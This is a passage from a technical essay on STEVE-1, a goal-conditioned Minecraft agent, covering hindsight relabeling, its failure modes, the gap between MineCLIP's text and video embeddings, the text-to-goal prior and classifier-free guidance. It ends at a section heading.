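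*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows why this can work without a reward. The left-hand factor equals the value that reinforcement learning would assign to the action if it rewarded the agent for reaching $z$, averaged over how the recorded players went on to behave. The frequencies in the data already contain this information, so nobody has to define the reward or estimate the values separately. But the policy only uses the values to reweight what players already do, whereas an agent that maximized the reward would turn toward the tree every time.

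The formula also shows what this training can't teach. If no player took an action in a given situation, the right-hand factor is zero whatever the goal. If no clip like $z$ occurs, there are no examples from which to learn the left-hand factor, and the network can only extrapolate from similar vectors. MineCLIP can embed a clip of a stunt that only YouTubers perform, and VPT may have learned the stunt from web video. But STEVE-1 learns to connect goal vectors with behavior only from its own 54 million frames, a limit that a similarity reward doesn't have.

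STEVE-1 also trained only on goals at most 200 steps ahead, so Lifshitz and colleagues acknowledge that any task longer than ten seconds falls outside its training.

### Where the ability comes from

To measure how much STEVE-1 depends on VPT pretraining, the team trained four versions on 100 million frames each, one from random weights and the others from different VPT models. The version without pretraining learned to collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. The best version started from a VPT model that Baker and colleagues had improved with reinforcement learning. Relabeling itself needs no reward, but the strongest result built on skills the VPT model had already learned from one.

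More training helped some tasks much more than others. Distance traveled hardly improved after 20 million frames, probably because VPT runs around and explores by default. Seed collection also leveled off by then, though at a poor level. The amounts of wood and dirt collected stayed roughly flat until about 60 million frames and then rose quickly. The dataset has 54 million frames, so that rise came after about one pass through the data. The model can still learn something new from repeated recordings because each pass draws new goals for them.

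Lifshitz and colleagues also varied the maximum distance between goals, trying 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps. Performance was best at around 200. They suggest that a longer gap adds noise because the early actions have less to do with the eventual goal. However, they tested the settings on short tasks such as collecting dirt, and they suspect that a longer gap would help with long tasks at the expense of short ones.

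They chose goals at random because it was simple and covered the possible goals widely and without bias. The drawback is that most moments in Minecraft are dull, so many of the goals are clips of something like a person crossing a field. They leave selecting more meaningful moments to later work.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested a related choice in a small experiment where policies had to move far left or far right along a line. They either counted every position as a success for one direction or counted only the outermost positions and discarded the rest. Discarding positions hurt performance when data was scarce, because too little remained, but helped when data was plentiful. Being selective about goals may therefore become worthwhile as the amount of recorded play grows.

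### From replayed failures to pure imitation

Hindsight relabeling became well known as an addition to reinforcement learning. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz and colleagues worked with simulated robots that almost never reached their targets and so almost never earned a reward. They kept each original attempt in the data and also stored it with a different target, such as the place where the object had ended up, which turned a failure into a success. The algorithm still estimated from rewards how good each action was.

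*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh et al., 2021), usually called GCSL, later dropped the rewards and the value estimates. Its agent plays, relabels its play with states it reached later, imitates the result and repeats the cycle. Lifshitz and colleagues name GCSL as one of the methods they modeled STEVE-1 on, along with Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from the total reward earned in the rest of a recording. STEVE-1 goes through the GCSL cycle only once, on recordings that others made.

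Dropping the value estimates makes training much simpler, but it removes failures from the data because each stretch of play is labeled only with goals it reached.

### Credit for luck

Suppose the goal is a clip of a cow at close range, and the cow is some distance away. Walking up to it always works, while standing still works one time in four because the cow may wander over. If half the recorded players walked and half stood still, the players walked in 80% of the recorded stretches that ended with a close cow. A policy that imitates those stretches stands still 20% of the time and reaches the goal in 85% of its attempts, whereas always walking would reach it every time.

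The result also depends on player habits unrelated to cows. If 90% of the players stood still, perhaps to sort their inventory, the policy walks only 31% of the time and succeeds in 48% of its attempts.

All the labels are correct, because a cow really did come close afterward. But the examples for this goal leave out every occasion when a player stood still and no cow came, because those stretches received other goals. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with an accurate reward would not learn to stand still, because it would usually get no reward for doing so.

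Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) described this problem in *You Can't Count on Luck*, before Paster and McIlraith worked on STEVE-1. In their simplest example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives the same reward half of the time, but its average reward is -2.5. If the data contains both actions equally often, a third of the recordings with a reward of 1 show the gamble. A policy given 1 as its goal therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is -0.17.

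They also prove which goals a perfectly fitted policy can reach reliably. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$. The policy reaches goal $z$ every time if and only if, in the data,

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

Hindsight relabeling requires that, once you know what the player did, knowing that the goal was reached tells you nothing more about how the world responded. The cow example doesn't meet this requirement, because the cow approaches a quarter of the players who stand still but all of those whose relabeled goal is a close cow.

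More data doesn't help, since it only gives a better estimate of the wrong quantity. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Paster and colleagues found that a policy given a target score didn't improve when they increased the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames.

ESPER replaces the goal with one that doesn't depend on luck. One network sorts recordings into groups, and another predicts what the world will do next. Training penalizes any grouping that makes this prediction easier, so the groups come to reflect what the player did rather than luck. ESPER then gives the policy the average reward of each group as its goal. Lucky and unlucky gamblers end up in the same group, with a low average. In the game 2048, the maximum success rate rose from 57% to 81%.

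It's unclear how to do the same for STEVE-1. A group of recordings has a meaningful average reward, but the average of a clip with a cow and a clip of an empty field may not describe anything a player could aim for. Paster and colleagues note that averages may suit visual goals less well, but did not test this. ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of how the world behaves, which is much harder to learn for Minecraft than for a puzzle.

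It is also unknown how much luck harms STEVE-1. Animals and monsters move unpredictably, and a player can't see what lies behind the next hill. If the player comes across a village there by chance, relabeling treats the village as the goal the player was walking toward. The ten-second limit should reduce this problem, because less can happen by chance in ten seconds than in a minute.

### Pooling players who wanted different things

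Relabeling also ignores what the player was trying to do. Eysenbach and colleagues describe its effect as two steps. It first averages the behavior of everyone who passed through a situation, whatever they were after, and then reweights that average toward actions that tend to lead to the goal.

If the policy fits the data perfectly, the reweighting produces a policy that reaches the goal at least as well as the averaged behavior. For STEVE-1, that would mean doing at least as well as players who had no particular interest in the goal. This guarantee is weak, because the policy can still do worse than a player who was trying to reach the goal. In a minimal example with two tasks and a single decision, relabeled imitation scored about 13% below the policies that had produced the data.

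Repeated relabeling and retraining can make a policy worse. In a test problem with three tasks and three actions, each new policy was trained on its predecessor's attempts. The policy became optimal for one task but worse than it had been at the start for the other two. STEVE-1 avoids this because it trains on recordings only once and never relabels its own attempts.

A policy trained by hindsight relabeling may still do poorly on goals that are rare in its data. In a small navigation problem, Eysenbach and colleagues asked for one goal nine times as often as another. Relabeled imitation learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because it averaged behavior collected for both goals, and most of that behavior headed toward the common one. The harm is limited to situations that people with different aims pass through, so averaging the behavior of house builders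 and diamond hunters has no effect if they never visit the same places.

Their repair is to train another policy that imitates the same data without a goal, $\pi_N(a \mid s)$, and divide by it:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, z) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s, z)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\; \beta(a \mid s, z),$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that collected the data while trying to reach $z$. In the cow example where 90% of players stood still, the ratio is $0.31/0.10$ for walking and $0.69/0.90$ for standing still. That is four to one, which matches how well the two actions work, so the habits of the players have dropped out. If the agent repeats the process with its own attempts, its odds of walking grow fourfold each time.

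Recorded play has no such $\beta$, because none of the contractors was trying to reach an embedding. STEVE-1 therefore can't use the repair unchanged, although classifier-free guidance amplifies the same ratio at run time.

On GCSL's own benchmark tasks, the repair produced a median improvement of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues filled the data with poor actions, and 62% when they restricted the range of goals. They suspect that the original tasks were accidentally easy because their data was close to evenly spread. STEVE-1's data is probably less even, since two of the contractors' three assignments were to build a house.

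### The same recipe in Crafter

*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) rebuilt VPT, MineCLIP and STEVE-1 for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. Crafter runs much faster than Minecraft and gives researchers full access to its internal state, which makes it easier to test parts of the method separately. But there is no large supply of recorded human play to imitate, so the team had to generate gameplay.

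Two expert agents trained with reinforcement learning for ten billion steps each, using the game's internal state instead of pixels. One learned to survive and unlock the game's 22 achievements, while the other also earned a reward for gathering items. Together they produced 20,000 recordings totaling about 158 million steps. C-VPT, the counterpart of VPT, learned to imitate the recorded play from pixels.

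Park and colleagues therefore still had to specify rewards, but for the experts that generated the training data. An expert trained on Crafter's standard reward had little reason to stay alive once it ran out of achievements, so its episodes ended early. A model that imitated it survived for 324 steps on average. After they added a penalty for dying, the imitator survived for 7,191. They also had to take away reward for items that the gathering expert placed in the world, because otherwise it could have earned points forever by placing a stone and mining it again. A policy trained only to imitate would not discover this exploit itself, but it would copy it from the expert.

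C-CLIP, the counterpart of MineCLIP, is trained on much cleaner data. Fifteen rules use the game's state to detect events such as obtaining stone or fleeing from a zombie, and each event is paired with a caption describing it. Each six-frame clip includes the frame after the action, so the outcome is visible. The captions match the footage more closely than YouTube narration does, but they cover only events that someone wrote a rule for.

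C-Steve-1 needed a different kind of relabeling. In Crafter, a player can place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and make a wooden sword in three consecutive steps, and a random interval could put all three under one goal. Park and colleagues therefore cut each recording wherever the caption changes and choose goals only within the resulting pieces, at most ten steps ahead. On four test tasks, this did at least as well as random intervals and was less sensitive to the maximum goal distance. This result supports the idea that random goals mix up unrelated actions. However, the method requires knowing where each event ends, which STEVE-1 didn't need.

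They also changed where the goal enters the network. STEVE-1 adds it before the transformer, while C-Steve-1 adds it just after, right before the network chooses an action. The test covered six tasks, such as placing a furnace or making a stone sword. The agent had the ingredients in hand and ten steps to finish. These are the average success rates:

| | Goal added before the transformer | Goal added after it |
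|---|---|---|
| Training all of the transformer's weights | 26.5% | 67.0% |
| Training a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 58.2% | 87.8% |

LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so its advantage suggests that ordinary fine-tuning damaged some of what C-VPT had learned. STEVE-1 might not gain as much from either change, because Crafter's actions are far simpler than mouse and keyboard control.

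Park and colleagues also gave more weight in training to actions that C-VPT would not have predicted without a goal. When players would take the same action whatever their goal, the policy learns little from it about what the goal means. On a slightly different set of six tasks, the weighting raised average success from 84.0% to 91.2%. Most of the gain came from placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe, and success fell slightly on three of the other tasks.

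The policy alone almost never completed long tasks. Starting with nothing and told only the final aim, C-Steve-1 never made an iron pickaxe or an iron sword in 100 attempts each, and it found a diamond once. When a hand-written planner gave it one short goal after another, it made the pickaxe in 44% of attempts, made the sword in 46% and found a diamond in 7%. Park and colleagues expected the policy to struggle without a planner, because training on goals within short pieces of play teaches it to reach the next event rather than work through a series of prerequisites. The agent also needed pretraining on the experts' play. Without it, the agent with the same planner made an iron pickaxe in 1% of attempts and never made an iron sword or found a diamond.

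## Turning a written instruction into a goal embedding

STEVE-1's policy trains on video embeddings, but a typed instruction such as "chop a tree" is encoded as a text embedding. MineCLIP's training makes that text embedding more similar to clips of tree-chopping than to other clips, but doesn't place it in the same region of the embedding space as the tree-chopping clips.

### Why text and video vectors stay apart

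In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that contrastive models place their two kinds of input in separate regions of the shared space. They called this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector. In CLIP, where every vector has length 1, the distance is 0.82. They also found a gap in VideoCLIP, the video-text model whose clip-cutting method MineCLIP follows. MineCLIP very probably has one too, since Fan and colleagues retrained only the last layers of CLIP's encoders.

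InfoNCE permits a gap between video and text embeddings because it depends only on the differences between similarities. Moving every text vector by the same amount therefore doesn't make it harder to pick the right text for a clip.

The cause of the gap is more disputed. Liang and colleagues point first to the starting weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. But training also contributes. When they trained a CLIP model from ordinary starting weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they rotated the text vectors to line up with the image vectors before training, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

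Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the difference between modalities by training two image encoders with identical starting weights on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but about 0.07 apart at 0.09 and above.

Their explanation starts from mistakes that the model can't correct. Write $a_{ij}$ for the similarity between clip $i$ and text $j$. When a wrong text scores higher than the right one and the temperature $\tau$ is low, the loss for that clip is roughly

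$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}.$$

If the right text has similarity 0.30, a wrong one has 0.32 and $\tau$ is 0.01, the loss is about 2. Halving all the differences between similarities reduces it to about 1 without improving the ranking. The model can do this by clustering the text embeddings tightly, some distance from the clip embedding. MineCLIP's training data has many mismatched transcripts, which cause many ranking mistakes that the model can't correct.

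*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) attributes the gap between image and text embeddings to captions that contain less information than the images. Nothing in an image determines which details its caption will mention, so the embeddings of even a correct pair can't match exactly. In the paper's synthetic data, the gap shrank as captions listed more of a digit's attributes, and it closed when they listed all of them. With real photographs, the gap was larger when the team deleted half or three quarters of each caption.

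Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap, the separation between the embeddings of different modalities. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the contrastive loss closes the gap if the encoders are powerful enough, even if each modality's vectors stay within a cone. A gap remains if the two sets of vectors collapse into different lower-dimensional subspaces. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, still found a gap in an idealized setting without the causes that earlier papers had proposed, and they attribute it to contrastive training itself.

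I think these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Yi and colleagues prove a result about the best possible solution, while Mager and colleagues explain what happens when a model can't reach it. Narrated YouTube footage makes a perfect match impossible.

### Why the policy has trouble with a text vector

The gap matters little for search or for a similarity reward that compares one instruction with several others, because a shift common to all the texts largely cancels out. A policy makes no such comparison. For a goal $z$, STEVE-1 adds the learned term $Wz + b$ to its visual features. Suppose the text embedding is $u = z + \delta$, where $z$ is the video embedding the policy needs and $\delta$ is the displacement between them. Then

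$$Wu + b = (Wz + b) + W\delta.$$

Training on video embeddings does not constrain $W\delta$ to be small or harmless. The policy might ignore the displacement, or act as if it had received a different goal.

Schrodi and colleagues found that simple shifts, such as subtracting the average displacement from every text vector, close the gap without improving performance on image tasks, partly because the image and text vectors are arranged differently. They compared the order of each class's nearest neighbors among the image vectors with the order among the text vectors. On a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse, most results were close to 0.5, the average for two unrelated orders. A constant shift can't correct this mismatch, but it might still be good enough for a policy that needs only a rough goal. Lifshitz and colleagues don't report trying one.

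Mager and colleagues instead reduce the gap during training. They replace some of the mismatched image-text pairs in the loss with pairs from the same modality, so that moving all the text away from all the images no longer lowers the loss. After they fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs with the ordinary loss, a linear classifier could tell image vectors from text vectors 99.98% of the time. With half of the mismatched pairs replaced, this fell to 54%, and retrieval was almost as accurate as before. A video-text model trained this way might need less translation from text vectors to video vectors, but the training wouldn't make a vague instruction more specific.

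### STEVE-1's prior

Lifshitz and colleagues translate the text embedding with a small learned model, an idea they took from unCLIP, the method behind the image generator DALL·E 2. In unCLIP, a model called the prior turns text into a plausible CLIP image embedding, and another model generates a picture from that embedding. STEVE-1 replaces the picture generator with a policy. For an instruction $y$ and a goal embedding $z$, the factorization is

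$$p(\text{behavior} \mid y) = p(z \mid y)\; p(\text{behavior} \mid z).$$

The prior models $p(z \mid y)$ and the policy models $p(\text{behavior} \mid z)$. Training doesn't require data that has both text and actions, because the policy can learn from recordings without text and the prior can learn from captioned clips without actions.

The factorization assumes that the sentence adds no information once the goal embedding is known, which is often false. For example, the instruction "chop a tree and leave the sheep alone" may produce an embedding of ordinary tree-chopping. Because the policy never receives the sentence itself, it can't recover the part about the sheep.

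The prior is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that can generate different outputs for the same input. This is useful because many clips fit "chop a tree", with different trees, distances and lighting, and their average might not look like any of them. In training, an encoder compresses a clip's embedding $z$ into a distribution over a code $c$ of 512 numbers. A decoder then tries to reconstruct $z$ from a sample of $c$ and the text embedding $u$. Written in the usual form for a CVAE, the loss is

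$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,u)}\Big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(c \mid z,u)\,\|\,p(c)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim q_\phi}\big[\log p_\phi(z \mid c,u)\big]\Big].$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the encoder, $p_\phi$ is the decoder and $p(c)$ is a fixed Gaussian distribution. (The formula in the paper leaves $z$ out of the encoder's inputs.) The right-hand term is large when the decoder reconstructs the clip's embedding badly. The KL term measures how far the encoder's codes are from the Gaussian, and its weight $\beta$ is 0.001.

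When a user types an instruction, there is no clip to encode, so the prior samples $c$ from the Gaussian and decodes it together with the text embedding. The same instruction can therefore produce a slightly different goal each time.

The prior doesn't take the agent's current observation as input, so it may produce a goal that shows an oak when the agent is among birches, and the policy has to handle the mismatch. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) describes an earlier design in which one policy generates a visual goal from both the instruction and the current observation, and a separately trained policy tries to reach it. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest giving their prior the observation too, to make text goals less ambiguous.

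### Mining the training pairs

To get labeled clips, the team built a web app that showed a person 16 frames from a random episode and asked for an instruction. They collected 2,000 labels in a few hours. The labeled clips total 27 minutes, or 0.06% of the recorded play.

They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, for another 8,000 instructions. These had no clips, so the team used MineCLIP to find some. For each of the 10,000 instructions, they searched 1,000 episodes (the paper's list of settings gives 2,000) for the five clips whose embeddings were closest to the instruction's. This produced 50,000 more pairs, so people had labeled fewer than 4% of the final pairs.

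The search relies on the same similarity score that is unreliable as a reward, so some of the clips it finds for "chop a tree" may show a player only looking at one. A thousand episodes contain about five million frames, and picking the top five favors clips whose scores are mistakenly high. Such a clip would earn an undeserved reward in reinforcement learning, but here the prior learns to imitate it as a correct answer. The prior may then translate "chop a tree" into a goal of looking at a tree, in which case even a policy that follows its goal perfectly will look at the tree instead of chopping it.

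MineCLIP's errors do less damage here than they would in a reward. The search can only return things that players really did, and it runs once, so no agent keeps adapting its behavior to whatever MineCLIP overrates. The hand-labeled pairs also help the prior learn correct translations, although mined pairs outnumber them 25 to 1.

The team found one systematic error. Many of the mined clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, so they moved every clip eight frames (0.4 seconds) later to make it more likely that the block breaks. This corrects the timing, but it doesn't fix clips in which the player never chops the tree.

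Training the prior with the mined pairs helped the agent collect dirt and seeds but slightly reduced how much wood it collected and how far it traveled. I would roughly expect this if the labels were more accurate for some instructions than for others, but the comparison with a prior trained without the pairs doesn't show which labels were wrong.

### How well the translation works

Lifshitz and colleagues tested whether they needed a prior. They trained two other policies, one on raw text embeddings alone and one on a mixture of raw text and video embeddings, and gave both raw text embeddings at run time. The policy trained only on video goals and used with the prior performed better.

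This supports the prior, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the modality gap. Even after the team added mined pairs, only about 2% of the goals in the mixed data were text, so the policy trained on it had little chance to learn what text embeddings mean. The comparison also omits the simplest case, a policy trained only on video and then given a text embedding.

In another experiment, they removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about 10% of the total, and retrained the prior. STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt when asked, though its performance dropped slightly across all tasks. They conclude that most of the language understanding comes from MineCLIP, and that the prior learns a fairly general translation between MineCLIP's text and video vectors. That seems right, but clips of digging could have stayed in the prior's training data under instructions such as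 "make a hole", and the policy had still trained on digging.

Text goals often did worse than visual goals. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that the prior may miss part of a sentence's meaning, and that a clip shows the desired behavior more precisely than a short phrase can. Human selection may also have helped the visual goals. The researchers used MineCLIP to search for clips close to a text prompt, much as they had when mining pairs, but a person then picked one that clearly showed the task being completed. No one checked the mined pairs this way. If false positives are common among them, some of the advantage of visual goals comes from human selection rather than from the use of video.

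### Why a clumsier sentence collects more dirt

The wording of an instruction has a large effect. Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 five prompts and counted the dirt it collected:

| Prompt | Average dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
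| One prompt joining "get dirt", "dig hole", "dig dirt", "gather a ton of dirt" and "collect dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The longest prompt collected almost three times as much dirt as "get dirt", and the intervals are far apart, though elsewhere the paper describes the improvement as twofold. Longer prompts also collected 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds. The team wrote them by combining related phrases, as people do with image generators.

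Part of the difference may come from the amount of dirt requested. "Gather a ton of dirt" is a request for more dirt, while one block is enough to satisfy "get dirt". Collecting more dirt therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent is following instructions better.

But I doubt this explains all of it, because a longer prompt also worked for wood, where it only repeats the request: "chop down the tree, gather wood, pick up wood, chop it down, break tree". STEVE-1 needs a sentence to map to a useful point in MineCLIP's space, and several near-synonyms may do this more reliably by diluting the odd associations of any one phrase. The text encoder also learned from what YouTubers say while playing, so a loose list of phrases may resemble its training data more than a short command does. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

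The seed prompt suggests another reason. Players get seeds by breaking tall grass, but "collect seeds" names the result, which is hard to see in a clip. The longer version adds "break tall grass" and "punch the ground", which describe what the footage looks like. Knowing how MineCLIP encodes the activity helps in writing such a prompt, but an ordinary user has no reason to know this.

Because of this sensitivity, a goal can be misspecified even when the person writes exactly what they want. "Get dirt" is a clear request, and the policy can evidently collect far more than 9.2 blocks, but the vector produced from those words doesn't elicit that behavior. Failure with one wording is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks the skill. Rewriting the prompt until the agent does better also indirectly tunes the goal vector, which a designer could instead adjust directly.

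### Using text without a translator

Majumdar et al. (2022) skipped the translation step in *ZSON*. Their agent has to find an object, such as a sink, in a building it has never seen. They instead trained it to find where a picture was taken, given the picture's embedding, which requires no labels for the objects in the building. After training, they replaced the picture's embedding with a text embedding from the same multimodal space.

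The agents found objects more often than agents from earlier methods that also weren't trained on the object task. Majumdar et al. describe the gains as similar to or larger than the 5% improvement from the 2020 winner of a navigation challenge to the 2021 winner. The agents could also follow "Find a kitchen sink" and "Find a sink and a stove", the second of which requires them to infer the room.

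So a policy trained on image embeddings can sometimes use text embeddings directly, despite the modality gap. This may work especially well for finding objects. Schrodi and colleagues found that most contrastive image-text models represent objects more strongly than attributes, because captions usually name the objects. The agent also only has to reach the object, so an embedding that mainly encodes "sink" is nearly sufficient. For an instruction like "chop a tree", an embedding that mainly encodes "tree" leaves out the action, which is the most important part.

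*Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes GRIF, which trains a robot's policy on goals given as images or text. The training data has 7,000 recordings of kitchen tasks with written instructions and 47,000 without. The policy learns to imitate all of them using goal images, and the labeled ones using text as well. It is therefore trained on text vectors for about 13% of the recordings, a much larger share than in STEVE-1's mixed-data experiment.

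GRIF also encodes the starting image and the goal image together and trains the result to match the instruction. The goal image for "put the towel next to the microwave" shows the whole kitchen, but the instruction is only about the towel. Encoding both images lets the shared vector leave out whatever stays the same between them. This reduces the information imbalance that Schrodi and colleagues blame for the modality gap, although He and Myers didn't set out to test that.

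Myers and He use InfoNCE as their alignment objective. At first they used random mismatched pairs, and the encoders often took the familiar shortcut of matching instructions to scenes and ignoring the task. They therefore drew up to half of the mismatches from other recordings of the same scene, so that recognizing the scene was no longer enough. MineCLIP's training has no equivalent step. An equivalent would contrast a clip of someone chopping a tree with one of someone standing in front of the same tree.

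The evaluation covered 15 real-world tasks in three scenes. A policy trained only on the labeled recordings completed none of the tasks because it handled objects too badly. A policy also trained on the unlabeled recordings, but without aligning the two kinds of goal, handled objects much better and followed common instructions, but still failed with more complex ones. GRIF generalized best and could pick out the right task when the scene allowed many others.

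GRIF still needs thousands of labeled robot recordings, while STEVE-1 used 2,000 labeled clips of less than a second each. Matching language to the change between two images also loses how an action is done. Myers and He give the example "pour the water slowly", where the first and last images can look the same however fast the robot pours. STEVE-1's goal clips do show motion, but each lasts only 0.8 seconds.

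## Conditioning, maximizing and classifier-free guidance

Reinforcement learning on a similarity reward tends to find behavior that the encoder wrongly scores as close to the goal, and trains the agent to repeat it. A goal-conditioned policy that uses the same encoder instead samples the behavior that usually came before clips like the goal in the recordings, so it makes mistakes only about as often as they appear there.

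For example, suppose the recordings contain 1,000 clips whose embeddings lie close to a tree-chopping goal. The player chops a tree in 950 of them and only stands facing the trunk in the other 50, but one of those 50 has the highest similarity score. A policy that maximizes the score converges on the behavior in that clip and fails every time. A conditioned policy imitates the actions that led to all 1,000 clips, so it fails about 5% of the time.

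However, the 5% is just the share of look-alikes. If 600 of the 1,000 clips are look-alikes, the conditioned policy fails about 60% of the time. This is quite possible with MineCLIP, because its score is high whenever the named object is in view, and players probably look at trees more often than they chop them. Conditioning can also do worse than maximizing. If the highest-scoring clip shows real chopping, the maximizer always succeeds, while the conditioned policy still fails at the same rate.

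The argument depends on how likely a look-alike is to get the highest score. If real and false clips had the same distribution of scores, the top clip would be false with probability 5% in the original example, and the two methods would fail equally often on average. The maximizer does worse if look-alikes tend to score higher, as they might when a trunk fills the screen. The strongest reason to prefer conditioning is that the maximizer isn't restricted to the 1,000 clips. It can try positions and camera angles that no player recorded, which gives it many more chances to find an error.

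Designers can also restrain a maximizer by penalizing it for departing from a reference policy. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, restate a standard result about the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \hat\pi(a \mid o)\, \exp\!\big(A(o,a)/\beta\big).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the reference policy, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $A(o,a)$ is the advantage, which is how much more reward action $a$ brings than the reference policy's average behavior in that situation. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the agent can move from the reference policy to gain reward. Conditioning and maximizing therefore differ partly in degree. STEVE-1 has a setting called classifier-free guidance that moves a conditioned policy toward maximizing after training.

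### Why STEVE-1 needed guidance

Lifshitz and colleagues found that their policy often ignored its goal and followed its default behavior. Baker and colleagues had seen the same thing when they gave VPT text instructions. The cloning loss makes this likely, because the policy makes 20 decisions per second, and the recent frames alone probably predict the player's next action quite well for most of them.

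Newer robot policies have the same problem. *LangForce* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. A version trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version with instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the camera view usually revealed the task. A policy can therefore score well on such a benchmark without using its instruction.

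To make STEVE-1 follow its goal more closely, Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed classifier-free guidance from image generation. At every step, the network predicts the next action twice, once with the goal $z$ and once without it. It can do both because training sometimes omitted the goal. Each prediction consists of logits, which are unnormalized log-probabilities, and guidance combines them:

$$\text{logits} = (1+w)\, f(o, z) - w\, f(o).$$

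When $w$ is 0, this is the ordinary conditioned policy. A positive $w$ amplifies the goal's effect on the policy. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes a similar correction for robots, amplifying the difference between the movements predicted with and without the instruction.

### What guidance maximizes

Turning the combined logits back into probabilities gives

$$\pi_w(a \mid o,z) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(a \mid o,z)^{1+w}}{\pi(a \mid o)^{w}}.$$

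For a perfectly fitted policy, $\pi(a \mid o,z)$ is proportional to $p(a \mid o)\, p(z \mid o,a)$, the product of players' habits and how often the goal clip follows the action. The numerator then contains $1+w$ copies of $p(a \mid o)$ and the denominator contains $w$, so one copy is left:

$$\pi_w(a \mid o,z) \;\propto\; p(a \mid o)\; p(z \mid o,a)^{1+w}.$$

The factor $p(z \mid o,a)$ acts as an implicit classifier, measuring how strongly each action indicates the goal. STEVE-1 doesn't compute it separately, since it follows from the ratio between the two predictions. The term for players' habits keeps an exponent of 1 however large $w$ is, while the classifier's exponent grows with $w$. In the limit, the policy always takes the action with the highest $p(z \mid o,a)$ among those that players take at all.

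Strong guidance therefore turns a sampler into a maximizer of the estimated chance that the goal clip will follow, whereas a similarity reward favors cosine similarity to a sentence. Guidance adjusts only the next action, and the agent never trains on the results, so it can't refine an exploit over thousands of attempts. But the encoder still determines which clips count as similar to the goal. If most clips near the goal embedding are look-alikes, a higher $w$ makes the agent better at producing them.

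Guidance can only amplify a difference that the network has learned. If the goal doesn't change the prediction, the ratio is 1 for every action and $w$ has no effect. If the goal changes the prediction slightly, a large exponent can still matter, since a ratio of 1.1 raised to the seventh power is nearly 2.

### How the rarest action can win

Suppose that an agent near a tree can walk on, turn toward the tree or attack. The probabilities without a goal and with a tree-chopping goal are again invented, and the rest follow from the formula:

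| | Walk on | Turn toward the tree | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a goal | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| With the goal, $w = 0$ | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| $w = 1$ | 0.565 | 0.301 | 0.134 |
| $w = 2$ | 0.301 | 0.370 | 0.329 |
| $w = 3$ | 0.113 | 0.319 | 0.568 |
| $w = 6$ | 0.002 | 0.066 | 0.933 |

The goal makes attacking four times as likely, turning twice as likely and walking on slightly less likely. At $w = 6$, guidance raises these ratios to the seventh power, which gives 16,384 for attacking, 128 for turning and about 0.37 for walking on. Multiplying by the probabilities without a goal gives weights of 163.84, 11.52 and 0.33. Attacking gets the largest weight because it is the strongest evidence of the goal, even though players with that goal attack only 4% of the time.

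If the ratios are correct, this is an improvement, because attacking is the action most likely to lead to the goal clip. But a small error can change the result greatly. Suppose the correct probability of attacking with the goal is 0.02, with the other 0.02 belonging to walking on. Correct predictions would then make the guided policy attack about 10% of the time instead of 93%. Yet the mistaken prediction raises the cloning loss at that moment by only about 1%, so training does little to correct it. Rare actions also have the fewest training examples, even though strong guidance makes accurate probabilities most important for them.

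Guidance is also less helpful for actions that serve many goals. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) shows this effect in a simple generative model of points in two clusters, around −1 and 1. Strong guidance pushed the samples away from the boundary between the clusters, where a point's label is ambiguous. For an agent, walking across a field is similarly ambiguous because it can lead to a tree, a sheep or a cave. The ratio for walking is then close to 1, so guidance can easily make an action with a falsely high ratio more likely than walking.

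### Measured effects in STEVE-1

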